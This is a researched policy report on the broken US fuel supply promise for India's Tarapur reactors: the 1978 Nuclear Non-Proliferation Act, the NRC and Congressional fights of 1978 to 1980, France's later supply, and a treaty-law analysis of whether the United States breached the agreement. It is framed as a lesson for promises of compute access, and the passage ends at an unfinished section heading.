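# Broken nuclear fuel supply assurances at Tarapur and Eurodif, and what they suggest for promises of compute access

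## What is a nuclear fuel supply assurance, and why did states depend on one?

A nuclear fuel supply assurance is a promise that a reactor's owner will keep receiving fuel under stated conditions. In 1963 the United States promised to fuel India's Tarapur reactors for thirty years, but it stopped after Congress changed the export conditions in 1978. Iran lent $1 billion for an enrichment plant in France and held a right to a tenth of its output through the multinational company Eurodif, but it never received any fuel. Buyers who want guaranteed access to AI computing power have a similar problem, because what they build also depends on something a foreign government can withhold.

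### Why a reactor ties its owner to a supplier

Most power reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to cool the core and to slow the neutrons that sustain the chain reaction. They cannot run on natural uranium, because only about 0.7% of it is uranium-235, the isotope that slow neutrons can split, and ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons to sustain a chain reaction at that concentration. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. *Nuclear Fuel Assurance*, a study by Neff and Jacoby (1979) for the US Department of Energy, puts the level that a light-water reactor needs at about 3%. Tarapur's fuel was enriched to at most about 2.7%. Enriched uranium below 20% is called low-enriched uranium, or LEU.

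Some reactors run on natural uranium, but the owner of a light-water reactor cannot convert it into one of these. The owner also generally cannot use fuel made for another reactor, because after enrichment a fabricator turns the uranium into oxide pellets and builds them into assemblies for a particular reactor. An owner whose supplier refuses to deliver therefore needs both a new enricher and a fabricator who can make assemblies of the right design.

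A cutoff of nuclear fuel takes effect more slowly than a cutoff of oil. Operators replace between a fifth and a third of a reactor's core roughly once a year. Neff and Jacoby estimated that a cut in mined uranium would not affect electricity output for nearly two years, and that only a stoppage after fabrication could do so within about three months. An operator can also make the fuel already in the core last about four months longer by dropping to 75% power early in a cycle. These delays give owners time to negotiate, but they do not help an owner who finds no other supplier.

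The fuel was cheap compared with the plant. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in March 1975 that the government charged $42.10 per separative work unit, the standard measure of enrichment effort. A 1,000-megawatt reactor needed about 100,000 units a year, which cost about $4.2 million. Buyers had more reason to worry about securing enrichment than about its price, because going without it could idle an entire power station.

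Buyers could have ended their dependence by building their own enrichment plants, but suppliers did not want them to, because the same process, carried further, produces the uranium enriched to more than 90% that weapons need. The three American plants, at Oak Ridge, Paducah and Portsmouth, began as military facilities. *Looking Back* (Squassoni, 2008) groups enrichment with reprocessing, the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used fuel, as steps that can yield material for either fuel or weapons. So suppliers sold LEU and kept the technology secret. Neff and Jacoby described a circle in which doubts about LEU supply gave countries a reason to build their own plants, the prospect of those plants led suppliers to attach new conditions to LEU, and the new conditions made the supply look less certain.

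### Safeguards and the treaty bargain

The conditions mostly concerned safeguards, the accounting and inspection that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to try to detect diversion of nuclear material to weapons. Safeguards can cover a single imported reactor and its fuel while other plants in the same country go uninspected. Full-scope safeguards cover all of a country's peaceful nuclear activities. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 requires full-scope safeguards for every member without nuclear weapons. Those members also promise not to make or acquire such weapons, and in return all parties undertake to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for peaceful use. The United States, and later other suppliers, interpreted that clause as excluding enrichment and reprocessing technology. Iran joined the treaty and India did not,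 so India could lawfully run uninspected plants alongside an inspected Tarapur. The US Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act (NNPA) of March 1978 ruled out that arrangement for countries supplied by the United States by making full-scope safeguards a condition of continued exports.

### One dominant seller, and the closed order book of 1974

Through the 1960s and early 1970s, a country that bought a light-water reactor had almost no source of fuel except the United States. France and Britain could enrich enough for their own needs and little more. The Soviet Union offered enrichment to Western Europe and Japan at slightly below US prices, but in 1979 US contracts still served roughly 90% of demand outside the centrally planned economies.

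Washington valued this position for more than the revenue. The NSSM 209 Study Group's *Report Prepared by an Ad Hoc Interagency Study Group*, which officials wrote for the White House in late 1974, counted foreign "dependence on us for periodic refueling" among the things that helped enforce non-proliferation promises. American policy thus made use of the buyers' dependence. A supplier that thinks this way will find it hard to promise never to withhold fuel to put pressure on a buyer.

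Capacity caused the first big shock. In May 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which owned the plants, changed its terms of sale. Customers now had to sign eight years before the first delivery, instead of about one year, and commit to at least ten years of supply. Anyone wanting first deliveries between July 1978 and June 1982 had to sign by 30 June 1974.

European utilities were slow to request American contracts at first. Many hoped to buy from two new European ventures, Eurodif and the British, Dutch and West German consortium Urenco, and few had firm plans for reactors that would need fuel in those years. At the end of May 1974, the AEC's Brussels office expected European requests for only seven reactors, but a month later it had requests for 33. GAO could not fully explain the rush, but it pointed to the oil crisis, which had sped up nuclear programs across Western Europe, and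 to doubts about whether the European plants would start on time. Even France, Eurodif's leading partner, asked for eight American contracts.

The AEC could not meet the demand under its own rules, which barred it from selling more than its plants could produce. It estimated that they could supply about 290,000 megawatts of reactors, or 320,000 if it changed how it ran them. According to an AEC statement held at the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, signed contracts grew from 107,000 megawatts in July 1973 to 273,000 by 30 June 1974, when requests for another 91,000 were waiting.

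The AEC had already suspended signing contracts on 9 June. On 6 August it announced how it would divide what was left. All 15 waiting American requests got standard contracts, as did 33 foreign ones. The other 45 foreign customers got conditional contracts, which would take effect only if US regulators approved recycling plutonium as reactor fuel, a step that would stretch the supply of enriched uranium. After that the AEC would sign no more long-term contracts. It expected private companies to build the next plants, but by early 1975 none had made a firm commitment to do so.

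Three days before he left office, President Nixon promised the 45 conditional customers that the United States would supply them in any event. GAO was not convinced that it could. If regulators refused to allow plutonium recycling and no private plant was built, the government could draw on a stockpile for a while, but GAO called supply after that "uncertain". Iran was among these customers. It had two provisional contracts, which Nixon had promised it in May, and conditional offers for six more reactors.

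Some of the shortage reflected contracts rather than actual demand for fuel. At a public meeting transcribed in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Proposed Briefing By DOE & Euratom Representatives on Export Matters* (1979), the Energy Department's uranium chief, Bill Voigt, agreed with a commissioner that it had been clear customers could never take the fuel as fast as they had contracted for it. In 1975 the government let customers postpone or cancel without charge, but it did not offer new long-term contracts until 1978.

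It is hard to say how far the closure pushed buyers to Europe. Eurodif dates from 1973 and Urenco is older, so the closure cannot have created either, but it did remove the main reason to wait. The NSSM 209 Study Group wrote of a "contracting gap" that was driving foreign customers to seek supply elsewhere, start their own programs or join enrichment alliances. A memorandum in the Ford Library shows that one side in a White House argument about the next plant held that the United States was already losing orders to the Soviet Union, France and Germany.

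The later cancellations are better evidence of what buyers feared, though the buyers had several motives. By mid-1979 customers had ended American contracts for six German reactors and one Spanish reactor, worth about $1 billion in all. The Germans went to Urenco and the Spanish to Eurodif, in which Spain was a partner. Voigt conceded that Bonn had pressed its utilities to buy from Urenco, but the utilities had also told him they worried about getting their material out of the United States. They were also leaving the cheaper seller, whose price advantage he put at $20 to $30 a unit, on a price of $88.65.

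### Four forms of assurance

Buyers could protect themselves with a government-to-government agreement, a commercial contract, a share in a plant or a stock of fuel. Most relied on more than one, and a weakness in one often made another ineffective.

A government-to-government agreement makes the trade lawful. US law required an Agreement for Cooperation before any reactor or fuel could be exported, and supply contracts were made under it. Such an agreement commits the supplier's government, which a contract with a company cannot do, but it may be vague about quantities. The American agreements typically offered "equitable access" to enrichment, which US officials had explained to Congress and to foreign governments as first come, first served. On that basis Japan would have received 25 standard contracts in August 1974 and Western Europe one. The AEC decided that this was not equitable and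 moved six of Japan's contracts to other customers, five of them European. The supplier's executive can reinterpret an agreement in this way, and its legislature can pass a law that overrides it. Because shipments also needed an export license, fuel could be held up even while an agreement was in force. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing in 1975, and in 1978 the NNPA set new criteria for it to apply.

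A commercial contract sets the terms the agreement leaves open, including amounts, dates, the basis of the price and what each side owes if it withdraws. The AEC's standard contract could run for thirty years, but a foreign customer's contract could not outlast the agreement. The AEC could also withdraw at no cost if a private American company could provide the service on reasonable terms. The enricher can interrupt a contract, through an accident or a refusal. So can its government, because a contract between buyer and seller does not bind a state that decides to forbid the export. Neff and Jacoby distinguished market risks, such as strikes and price swings, which the parties can divide between them in the contract, from "sovereign" risks, which they cannot.

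Part-ownership of a plant gives the buyer some say in the business and a claim on output, which can be large. Italy's 25% of Eurodif would have sustained 23,000 megawatts of reactors, when Italy expected to have at most 4,000 in the early to mid-1980s. Any further benefits depend on how the venture is set up. Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* contrasts Urenco, which rests on an international agreement among three governments, with Eurodif, where French law alone governed the plant and only France had access to the technology. The IAEA's *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005) praised the Eurodif arrangement because partners who never see the technology cannot copy it. Without the technology, though, partners have only shares in a plant abroad, and the host state can block their fuel exports even though they are shareholders.

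A physical stock is the only form of assurance that works without anyone's further cooperation, provided that it is on the buyer's own territory. If it is abroad, the host government can withhold it. The stage of processing also matters, because natural uranium doesn't help if an enricher refuses service, while finished fuel assemblies can go straight into the reactor. By 1979 many utilities in industrialized countries held at least one or two years' supply, and developing countries held somewhat less. A stock eventually runs out, and it may also come with conditions. The NNPA required new agreements to let the United States demand the return of exported material if the buyer set off a nuclear explosive or abandoned its IAEA safeguards.

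### Words for an interrupted supply

When fuel does not arrive, the buyer's claim depends on the reason. The definitions below are working definitions, and courts in different countries define some of the terms differently.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Delivery is late, but the supplier still accepts that it must deliver | Some US shipments waited three to four months after the NNPA passed |
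| Lapse | The contract ends by its own terms, because its period runs out or a condition fails | Egypt's 1974 US contract would end automatically if no Agreement for Cooperation was in force by September 1975 or a later agreed date |
| Breach | A party fails to do what a contract in force requires, without an excuse that the contract allows | An enricher sells a customer's contracted fuel to someone else |
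| Repudiation | A party declares, in words or conduct, that it will no longer perform the contract | Iran cancels its Eurodif contracts in 1979 |
| Change in the supplier's law | The supplier's state alters the conditions on which exports are legal | The NNPA requires full-scope safeguards |

A change in the supplier's law differs from the other four because it is a cause of interruption and does not determine what has happened to the contract. If the buyer accepts the new conditions, the result may be only a delay. If the buyer refuses, the supplier may be in breach, or the original agreement may have allowed for new laws and excused it. For example, Canada tightened its export rules in December 1976 and in 1977 withheld uranium that Japan and others already had under contract. The buyers had not violated their contracts, but they had to negotiate new terms to get the material.

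A supplier also has a stronger case for refusing to deliver if the buyer has already repudiated the contract than if the buyer is still willing to pay. The two sides may disagree about which term applies. When Iran asked for Eurodif fuel in 1991, France answered that the contract had expired the year before, which would make this a lapse. Iran has since treated the refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable.

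## What did the United States promise India for Tarapur, and how did the supply end?

The Tarapur Atomic Power Station stands on India's west coast, north of Bombay. General Electric built its two boiling-water reactors, a common type of light-water reactor, in the 1960s. India had no plant to enrich uranium for them, but it later had one to fabricate the fuel, the Nuclear Fuel Complex at Hyderabad. If American deliveries failed, India would therefore need a new source of enriched uranium but could still fabricate the fuel itself.

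### The terms of 1963

The United States and India signed an Agreement for Cooperation in August 1963, and it came into force that October for thirty years. In the debate printed in the Parliament of India's *Supply of nuclear fuel by USA* (1980), the foreign minister, P. V. Narasimha Rao, said the United States was committed to provide fuel as Tarapur needed it until October 1993, and in return India was to run the reactors on no other fuel.

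American opponents of the exports described the bargain in the same way. In a March 1979 dissent, Victor Gilinsky and Peter Bradford, two of the five NRC commissioners, noted that Article II A paired India's exclusive use of American fuel with an American guarantee to supply it. Their dissent is filed with a memorandum by the NRC's general counsel, Bickwit (1980), in *Application of Sections 127 and 128 of the Atomic Energy Act*.

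The agreement also limited how far India could protect itself. The exclusivity clause kept it from arranging a second supplier in advance. Another clause capped the enriched uranium it could hold at one full loading of the station, plus any extra that "in the opinion of the parties" was necessary for efficient and continuous operation. At a joint committee hearing of the U.S. Senate (1980), Senator John Glenn quoted this clause and asked whether the United States could withhold whatever it judged to be excess and still comply with the agreement. John Ahearne, the NRC's chairman, answered that both parties had to agree on the amount. On either reading, India could not decide by itself to build up a reserve of several years.

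In return for the fuel, India accepted safeguards on the station and what it produced. India also needed American approval to reprocess the used fuel or transfer it to another country, and the United States understood the agreement to forbid any use in nuclear explosives. In January 1971 the two governments and the IAEA signed a further agreement for the agency to apply the safeguards. These agreements did not cover the rest of India's nuclear program. A contract of sale, signed in May 1966, implemented the supply promise and required India to comply with American law. Gilinsky and Bradford later cited that requirement against India's claim to the fuel.

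### The 1974 test and the first delays

On 18 May 1974 India set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion. Glenn told the hearing that the material for it came from a Canadian research reactor that no one inspected. The United States had supplied the reactor with heavy water, which lets a reactor run on natural uranium. In 1970 Washington had given India a note stating that American material was not to be used in any nuclear explosive.

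India used material from another peaceful project in the test, not Tarapur's fuel. That diversion made American legislators doubt any promise that covered only one plant. The League of Conservation Voters' *Sale of Nuclear Fuel to India*, a page scoring legislators' votes, later claimed wrongly that India had made its bomb with earlier shipments of nuclear fuel.

The delays began after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over export licensing in 1975. Tarapur became one of its most contested subjects, and the commission's *Memorandum and Order* (1980) lists six formal decisions on the station between 1976 and 1979. The delays affected how India ran the plant. In a September 1978 memorandum printed with the Senate hearing, James Michel, the State Department's deputy legal adviser, wrote that India was already running the reactors below capacity to save fuel, even though the region demanded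 more electricity than Tarapur could produce at full power. He added that the previous year's shipment had gone by air to keep the fabrication plant working efficiently.

### How the 1978 law worked

President Carter signed the NNPA on 10 March 1978. Glenn, its chief sponsor in the Senate, called the Indian test a prime motivation for it, and the House committee that handled the bill expected India and South Africa to feel its main new requirement most. The act turned each fuel shipment into a separate decision with these steps:

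1. The buyer or its agent applied to the NRC for an export license. India's agent was the Edlow International Company.
2. The State Department sent the NRC the executive branch's opinion on whether the export met the legal criteria.
3. The commissioners decided whether they could find, on a reasonable judgment of the buyer's assurances, that it did. Section 127 of the amended Atomic Energy Act set six criteria, which included IAEA safeguards on the export, no use in explosives, and American consent to reprocessing. Section 128 added full-scope safeguards. If the commissioners could make the findings, they issued the license.
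4. If they could not, they had no power to refuse the export. They had to refer it to the President.
5. The President could authorize it by executive order, if he determined that withholding it would seriously prejudice American non-proliferation aims or otherwise endanger the common defense and security.
6. Congress then had 60 days of continuous session in which to overturn the order. This took a resolution of both houses, which the President could not veto.

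India could therefore get its fuel if either the NRC or the President approved, and Congress could block the President's order only if both houses rejected it. A commercial customer might still find the process alarming, because no deadline forced the executive branch to give its opinion promptly and any shipment could set off a public political fight. Commissioner Richard Kennedy, whose views are filed with Bickwit's memorandum, complained that governments normally speak with one voice, but trading partners would hear a "cacophony" and not know which voice to believe.

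The act delayed the requirement for full-scope safeguards to allow time for negotiation. The requirement covered applications filed after 10 September 1979, eighteen months after the act became law. It also covered earlier applications if the first export under them "would occur" on or after 10 March 1980, two years after the act became law. Nobody seriously expected India to accept full-scope safeguards. Unless a president made an exception, the law would probably cause the supply promise to fail in March 1980, with thirteen years still to run.

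### The licenses of 1978 and 1979

That prospect caused trouble even before the grace period ended. Successive Indian governments had held that their duties under the 1963 agreement lasted only as long as the American fuel kept coming. In April 1978 the NRC considered its first export to India under the new act and could not find that the section 127 criteria were met. Gilinsky and Bradford explained that American law threatened to stop the fuel in 1980, that India might treat a stoppage as releasing it from its promises, and that the promises were therefore not firm enough to satisfy the same law.

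The NRC referred the application to President Carter on 24 April, and he authorized the shipment three days later. On 12 July the House rejected a resolution to block it, voting 227 to 181 according to Voteview's *95th Congress > House > Vote 1172*. The Senate never voted. By March 1979 the NRC had considered more than a hundred major export applications under the act, and this was the only one it had sent to the President.

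The NRC approved the next application, for 16,804 kg of uranium, on 23 March 1979, with Gilinsky and Bradford dissenting. Kennedy and Joseph Hendrie argued that Congress had meant exports to India to continue during the grace period. Ahearne's reasons had more to do with the conduct of the Indian government at the time. Prime Minister Morarji Desai had turned away from nuclear explosions, and Ahearne wrote that Desai's government had acted "responsibly and courageously". Desai left office before the end of the summer, and Indira Gandhi, who had been prime minister during India's 1974 nuclear test, returned to power in January 1980.

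### Two applications and a missed date

India had two more applications in progress, each for 19,858.8 kg of enriched uranium. It filed the second on 17 August 1979. The NRC's order dates the first to 1 November 1977, but the State Department gives 20 September 1978. The later date is more likely, because Carter's message to Congress and The Christian Science Monitor's *India pleased with plans by US to sell it uranium* (1980) also give September 1978. Whichever date is right, India filed both applications before the September 1979 cutoff, but neither shipment left before March 1980.

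The executive branch caused much of this delay. The State Department recommended the first license on 28 March 1979 and answered a round of NRC questions in July. On 15 August the commission asked what the change of government in New Delhi meant for the application. State replied on 7 May 1980, almost nine months later and eight weeks after the March date. In the same letter it recommended the second license.

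Michel attributed the missed date entirely to "protracted delays" by the American government and thought it harsh to make India suffer for them. Bickwit thought the NRC could backdate a license if a bureaucratic error had caused an injustice, but he saw no error here, because the executive branch had spent the intervening months negotiating with India over full-scope safeguards. The Christian Science Monitor reported that Washington had resisted the requests during those negotiations. Whatever the reason for each unanswered letter, the United States was withholding fuel it had promised while asking India for a new concession.

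The two agencies then disagreed about what the March date meant. The act applied the new requirement to an application that "is filed" after one date and to an export that "would occur" after another. Michel took "would occur" to refer to the shipping date that an applicant reasonably expected when applying. The original bills had imposed a fixed cutoff after eighteen months, but Congress softened it in a compromise with the administration. He argued that the compromise left a rule against filing early to escape the requirement. India had not done that, because each application covered one year's fuel and named a shipping date before March 1980.

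Bickwit called State's position "not defensible". He pointed to a 1975 application to send highly enriched uranium to South Africa, on which the executive branch had still not given its opinion. If the expected shipping date counted, he argued, that material could leave many years later without full-scope safeguards, which Congress plainly had not intended. He also quoted Joseph Nye, a State Department official, who had told two congressional committees in May 1978 that a recipient had to have all its peaceful activities under safeguards within two years. Michel replied that only three other pending cases, for South Africa, Argentina and Spain, raised the same problem, and that the NRC could judge each on its facts.

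The law was less clear than Bickwit made it sound. Two months earlier, other NRC lawyers had studied the same wording for the Spanish application and found the question "extremely close", though they leaned toward a firm deadline. The State Department had a fair argument from the text, but Nye's testimony suggests that it adopted this argument only when it needed a way to keep supplying India.

### The decisions of May and June 1980

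On 16 May 1980, in order CLI-80-18, the commissioners ruled that they could not find that the two fuel shipments met sections 127 and 128. They made a similar finding about five applications for replacement parts. The vote was 4-0, and the order records that the fifth commissioner, Kennedy, who was absent, would have voted for it.

The commissioners disagreed about nearly everything else. Hendrie's decision depended on the March date, and he thought that once it applied, India's other assurances became doubtful too. Ahearne withdrew the confidence he had expressed a year before, because Desai had left office and Gandhi had not ruled out further "peaceful" explosions. Gilinsky, with Bradford's general agreement, warned that other countries would quickly ask for their own exemptions. Kennedy wanted the President to authorize the exports, but the order made no recommendation.

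On 9 May, before the NRC ruled, a State Department official confirmed that Carter was prepared to authorize the export if the NRC did not approve it, so the ruling did not decide the outcome.

Under the law, Carter could have waived the full-scope requirement for India first and then asked the NRC to judge the remaining criteria. Hendrie told the Senate hearing that a majority might well have approved the exports in that case, and Ahearne said much the same. The administration instead argued that the requirement did not apply, which let it deny that it was making an exception. As a result, the NRC ruled against it unanimously, and its opponents in Congress could then quote the ruling.

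Carter signed his order on 19 June, the second day of the hearing. It covered both fuel shipments, 39,718 kg in total, and the replacement parts. In his accompanying message, *Export of Special Nuclear Material and Components to India* (Carter, 1980), he maintained that both applications fell within the grace period and so set no precedent. Most of his reasons concerned what India might do if the fuel stopped. India could claim that the United States had broken the agreement and that India was now free to reprocess the used fuel. He argued that supplying Tarapur would keep the safeguards and American controls in place and the two governments talking. He also wrote that he wanted closer ties with a large democracy in the region after the revolution in Iran and the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan.

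A State Department fact sheet printed with the hearing added that India might take Tarapur out of IAEA safeguards, which no country had yet done with any plant. Henry Rowen, a Stanford professor who testified against the shipments, thought this reasoning amounted to giving in to blackmail. The administration was now weighing the benefits and drawbacks of keeping the 1963 promise, and events in Kabul and Tehran had changed them. It no longer argued mainly that the promise had to be kept.

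### Congress comes within two votes

On 10 September the Senate Foreign Relations Committee voted 8 to 7 to block the shipments, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee also voted against them. That same day Secretary of State Edmund Muskie gave the Senate committee's chairman, Frank Church, three written assurances, summarized in a note to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in India* (1980). The administration would not authorize the second shipment until Tarapur required it, would consult Congress beforehand, and would not send the fuel if India tested another nuclear device.

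The full House voted against the exports on 18 September, probably by 298 to 98. The New York Times, as quoted in the State Department's *Editorial Note*, and The Christian Science Monitor's *House votes to block A-fuel sale to India* both reported that count at the time, while the League of Conservation Voters gives 298 to 97. Opponents of the exports argued that sending fuel to a country that had tested a nuclear device and refused inspections would encourage others to do the same. Supporters replied that the House was punishing India for its friendship with the Soviet Union.

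The exports then depended on the Senate, which voted on 24 September after more than seven hours of debate. Carter telephoned wavering senators from Air Force One. According to Voteview's *96th Congress > Senate > Vote 948*, 46 senators supported the resolution of disapproval and 48 opposed it. The exports could go ahead because only one house had rejected them.

In *Shipment of Nuclear Fuel to India* (1980), the White House welcomed the result, saying it would help persuade India to accept full-scope safeguards. The Indian government thanked Carter and Muskie, but it had little reason to feel secure. During an election campaign, the president had to lobby personally for fuel his country had promised seventeen years earlier, and he would have lost in Congress if two votes had gone the other way.

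The first of the two shipments arrived, but the second apparently did not. Under Muskie's assurances, the second depended on need and on further talks with Congress, and Ahearne had told the June hearing that India would not need it until about September 1981. By then the two governments were discussing how to end the supply altogether. It is unclear whether anyone formally cancelled the authorization or it just went unused.

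### How much fuel India had

The argument over the second shipment rested partly on estimates of how much fuel India had. Gilinsky wrote in May 1980 that he understood India had enough to run the reactors until the beginning of 1983, and that both shipments together would extend this to about 1985. Other officials gave much more alarming accounts. Michel wrote that in August 1979 Tarapur's supply of fresh fuel was "virtually exhausted".

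NRC staff memoranda printed with the Senate hearing explain much of the gap. The staff calculated how many refuelings the finished assemblies and the uranium waiting at the fabrication plant would cover. Each new assembly held 140 kg of uranium in three grades, including 85.6 kg of the most enriched grade (2.66%), which would run out first. With the first of the two shipments, India would have 34,445 kg of that grade, enough for 402 assemblies in addition to the 97 already complete. After a small deduction for processing losses, the State Department put the total at 488. At 60 assemblies per refueling, that was enough for eight refuelings, or four for each reactor.

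| Fuel available | First reactor could run until | Second reactor could run until |
|---|---|---|
| Existing stock and the 1979 shipment | May 1983 | December 1982 |
| The same, plus the first 1980 shipment | August 1984 | March 1984 |

The weak point in these estimates is the assumption of 60 assemblies per refueling, which is about what Tarapur's operators were using because they were economizing. The NRC staff's own memorandum gave 85 as the optimum, and at that rate the 488 assemblies would have covered fewer than six refuelings. The State Department reported that refueling with only 60 to 65 assemblies had cut power to about 70% of the design level, and that India had chosen to operate this way largely because it was uncertain about future supplies. The NRC staff observed that State had left out another problem, a shortage of storage space for used fuel, so not all of the lost output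 can be blamed on the United States. Still, part of the apparent surplus existed only because India was generating less electricity than it wanted.

There was also disagreement over when the fuel was needed. In January 1980 the staff calculated that India's requested dates would keep the Nuclear Fuel Complex working at its best rate, but that the reactors could wait another eighteen months. To keep the fabrication plant running normally, the first shipment would have to leave by air no later than August 1980. Even so, Michel's phrase is hard to accept, because the store was not empty. In July 1979 the plant had 13,228 kg of the 2.66% grade available or in process, enough for about 154 assemblies. That was slightly less than one optimum refueling for each reactor, which is a thin reserve for a plant meant to run at full power.

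India's orders also contained too little uranium of the 2.66% grade and too much of the least enriched grade. The staff calculated that a further order of about twelve cylinders, ten of them at 2.66%, would use up the surplus and support three more refuelings. They could not explain why India had ordered this mix.

The American papers from these years describe two reactors running at reduced power, and none mentions a reactor standing idle for lack of fuel. The staff's estimates suggest that, at that power, one shipment was enough until 1984. French fuel began to arrive in 1983, so the change of supplier probably never stopped the plant, although India had already lost electricity because of the years of uncertainty before it.

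### France takes over

Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, and that April American and Indian officials began talks on an "amicable termination" of the supply arrangement. Both sides had reasons to want one. The administration could expect every new license to bring a repeat of the 1980 struggle, and any later application would indisputably fall under the full-scope requirement. India could not plan Tarapur's operation around annual votes in Washington. But ending the agreement outright would have raised the question of who controlled the used fuel already in India, on which the two governments disagreed.

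When Gandhi visited Washington in July 1982, the two governments proposed that France supply the enriched uranium in place of the United States, while the 1963 agreement stayed in force. France did not then require full-scope safeguards from its customers, so India got its fuel without opening its other nuclear plants to inspection. The arrangement kept the inspections at Tarapur and let the American administration avoid both an open breach and another fight in Congress.

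France and India then quarreled over what would happen after the agreement expired in October 1993. France wanted safeguards to continue on the material it supplied, but India argued that its obligations would end with the agreement. Deliveries nevertheless began in May 1983, almost three years after Carter's order.

Finding a new source of enriched uranium did not end India's dependence on the United States, because the reactors were American and needed American parts. The NRC had been unable to approve even replacement parts in 1980, and by 1983 the problem had become pressing. In mid-1983 the Reagan administration promised that India would get the parts, from the United States if no other supplier could provide them. Congress was still uneasy, and in August nine senators, including Glenn, introduced *Senate Resolution 198* (1983) on the export of reactor components. The resolution acknowledged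 that India had made an "urgent request" for parts for Tarapur and noted that India was not a party to the NPT.

### Supply after 1993

France stopped supplying fuel when the 1963 agreement expired in October 1993. By then, France and the other members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting states that sets common rules, had made full-scope safeguards a condition of new exports. India still kept Tarapur under IAEA inspection through a new agreement with the agency.

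China, which was not yet a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, supplied enriched uranium in 1995. Russia, which was a member, supplied more in 2001 and 2006. It justified the sales under an exception for fuel needed to operate a plant safely, over objections from the United States and others. The 2008 agreement between the United States and India opened the wider market to India.

Tarapur has therefore run on uranium from four countries. India was never without a willing seller for long, but each new supplier sold to it for its own political reasons, and the 1963 agreement did not oblige any of them to do so.

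## Did the United States break its agreement with India?

No court ever ruled on whether the United States broke the 1963 agreement. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute between states only if both consent. When a member of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of India's parliament, asked in April 1981 whether the government would go to the court, the foreign minister, Narasimha Rao, answered that India did not wish to go to any court or complain anywhere (Lok Sabha, *Reported decision of United States Government to terminate nuclear fuel supply agreement*, 1981). Any judgment therefore depends on the agreement's wording, the general law of treaties and how the two governments behaved.

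### The wording of the promise

The text sent to the U.S. Congress in 1963 contains a firm commitment. Under Article II, the Atomic Energy Commission "will sell" India, "as needed, all requirements" of enriched uranium for Tarapur during the period of the agreement. The only limit on the total was 14,500 kg of uranium-235. By 1980 India had received a little over 200 tons of uranium. At the enrichment of India's latest orders, that amount would contain roughly 5,000 kg of uranium-235, so the limit did not justify stopping shipments.

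Article V made exports of reactor equipment "subject to applicable laws, regulations and license requirements" of both countries, and it excluded nuclear fuel. When the NRC could not approve replacement parts in 1980, the United States could therefore point to a condition that India had accepted. Article II has no such condition for fuel. An American lawyer could reply that Article V dealt with private exporters, who needed licenses, while the government sold the fuel itself and had no reason to mention licensing in 1963.

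The agreement also allowed the United States to suspend or terminate it if India broke its guarantees or the safeguards provisions and did not correct the breach within a reasonable time. Either side could also terminate if they failed to agree on bringing in IAEA safeguards, but the 1971 agreement with the agency removed that possibility. Neither provision covered a change of policy in Congress.

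Washington's best textual defense was that Article II left the "terms, conditions, and delivery schedules" to a later contract. That contract, signed in 1966, required India to comply with American law. If that clause covered laws passed after 1966, India had agreed in advance to whatever Congress might require. That reading would leave little of the thirty-year promise, because Congress could end it with a new statute. On a narrower reading, India had to follow American licensing procedures but did not have to accept new conditions on its other nuclear plants.

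Prime Minister Morarji Desai came close to the narrower view in March 1978, less than two weeks after the NNPA became law. In the Lok Sabha's *Reported Decision of United States to Put off Release of Enriched Uranium* (1978), a member asked him whether the agreement allowed the NRC to delay a shipment. He replied that a delay was "not outside the agreement", because each country had to follow its own procedure.

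The two governments addressed the point explicitly in the new agreement they negotiated in 2007. Under Article 2(1), each country carries out the agreement in accordance with its own laws and license requirements ("The World and Japan" Database, 2007). A similar clause in the 1963 agreement would have given the United States a much better case.

### Retroactivity and the law of treaties

Rao argued that the United States could not apply a 1978 law retroactively to an agreement that had "the force of a treaty". He said both governments had completed the constitutional steps needed to bring the agreement into force. American negotiators answered in April 1981 that their existing laws bound them and that they could not offer hope of further fuel.

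The NNPA set conditions for future exports, including exports that the United States had already promised. It did not penalize or undo past shipments, so "retroactive" was not quite the right word for it. India's real objection was that one party to an agreement had changed its terms without the other's consent. Rao came closer to saying this in a 1982 debate in the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, when he said that no domestic legislation could adversely affect supplies before 1993 (*Supply of Nuclear fuel for the Tarapur Atomic Power Plant*).

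Customary international law, which consists of rules that states follow because they accept them as law, bound both governments. The usual statement of the rules on treaties is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969. Several of its articles, including those that matter here, largely restate customary law. The Convention itself did not govern the Tarapur agreement, because it applies only to treaties made between its parties after it came into force in January 1980. The United States signed it in 1970 but never ratified it, and India never joined.

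Under Article 27, a state may not use its domestic law to justify failing to perform a treaty. The rule is much older than the Convention, and the Permanent Court of International Justice applied it to national constitutions in 1932. American courts do let a later statute override an earlier international agreement, so officials in Washington were right that the NNPA limited what they could do. But such an override applies only inside the United States, and the obligation to India remained. The Senate had never approved the agreement as a treaty under the US Constitution, but international law treats a binding written agreement between states as a treaty, whatever they call it.

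The United States also somewhat overstated its inability to supply the fuel. Carter had twice authorized shipments that the NRC could not approve. Rao told the Rajya Sabha that the Americans had said their Congress would not agree. Congressional opposition was a serious political obstacle, but it did not make supplying the fuel impossible.

Under Article 60, a party commits a material breach if it repudiates a treaty without legal grounds or violates a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. A bilateral treaty does not end automatically when this happens, but the other party may invoke the breach to suspend or terminate it. Fuel was the main thing India received under the 1963 agreement, so a refusal to supply it would be a material breach, but India never invoked one.

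A state may also seek to withdraw because of a fundamental change of circumstances, but Article 62 makes this difficult. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the old circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the obligations they still have to perform. A new policy in Congress would hardly meet these conditions, since any state could then escape a treaty by changing its own policy. India's 1974 nuclear explosion makes a stronger case. Milhollin (1987) argued in *Stopping the Indian Bomb* that a second nuclear test would let the United States suspend the Tarapur agreement on this ground.

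If a second test would have justified ending supply, the first might have too, but the United States kept supplying fuel for six years after it. Under Article 45, a state that learns of such a change or breach and continues with the treaty can lose the right to cite it as grounds for ending or suspending the treaty.

### Did India's 1974 test come first?

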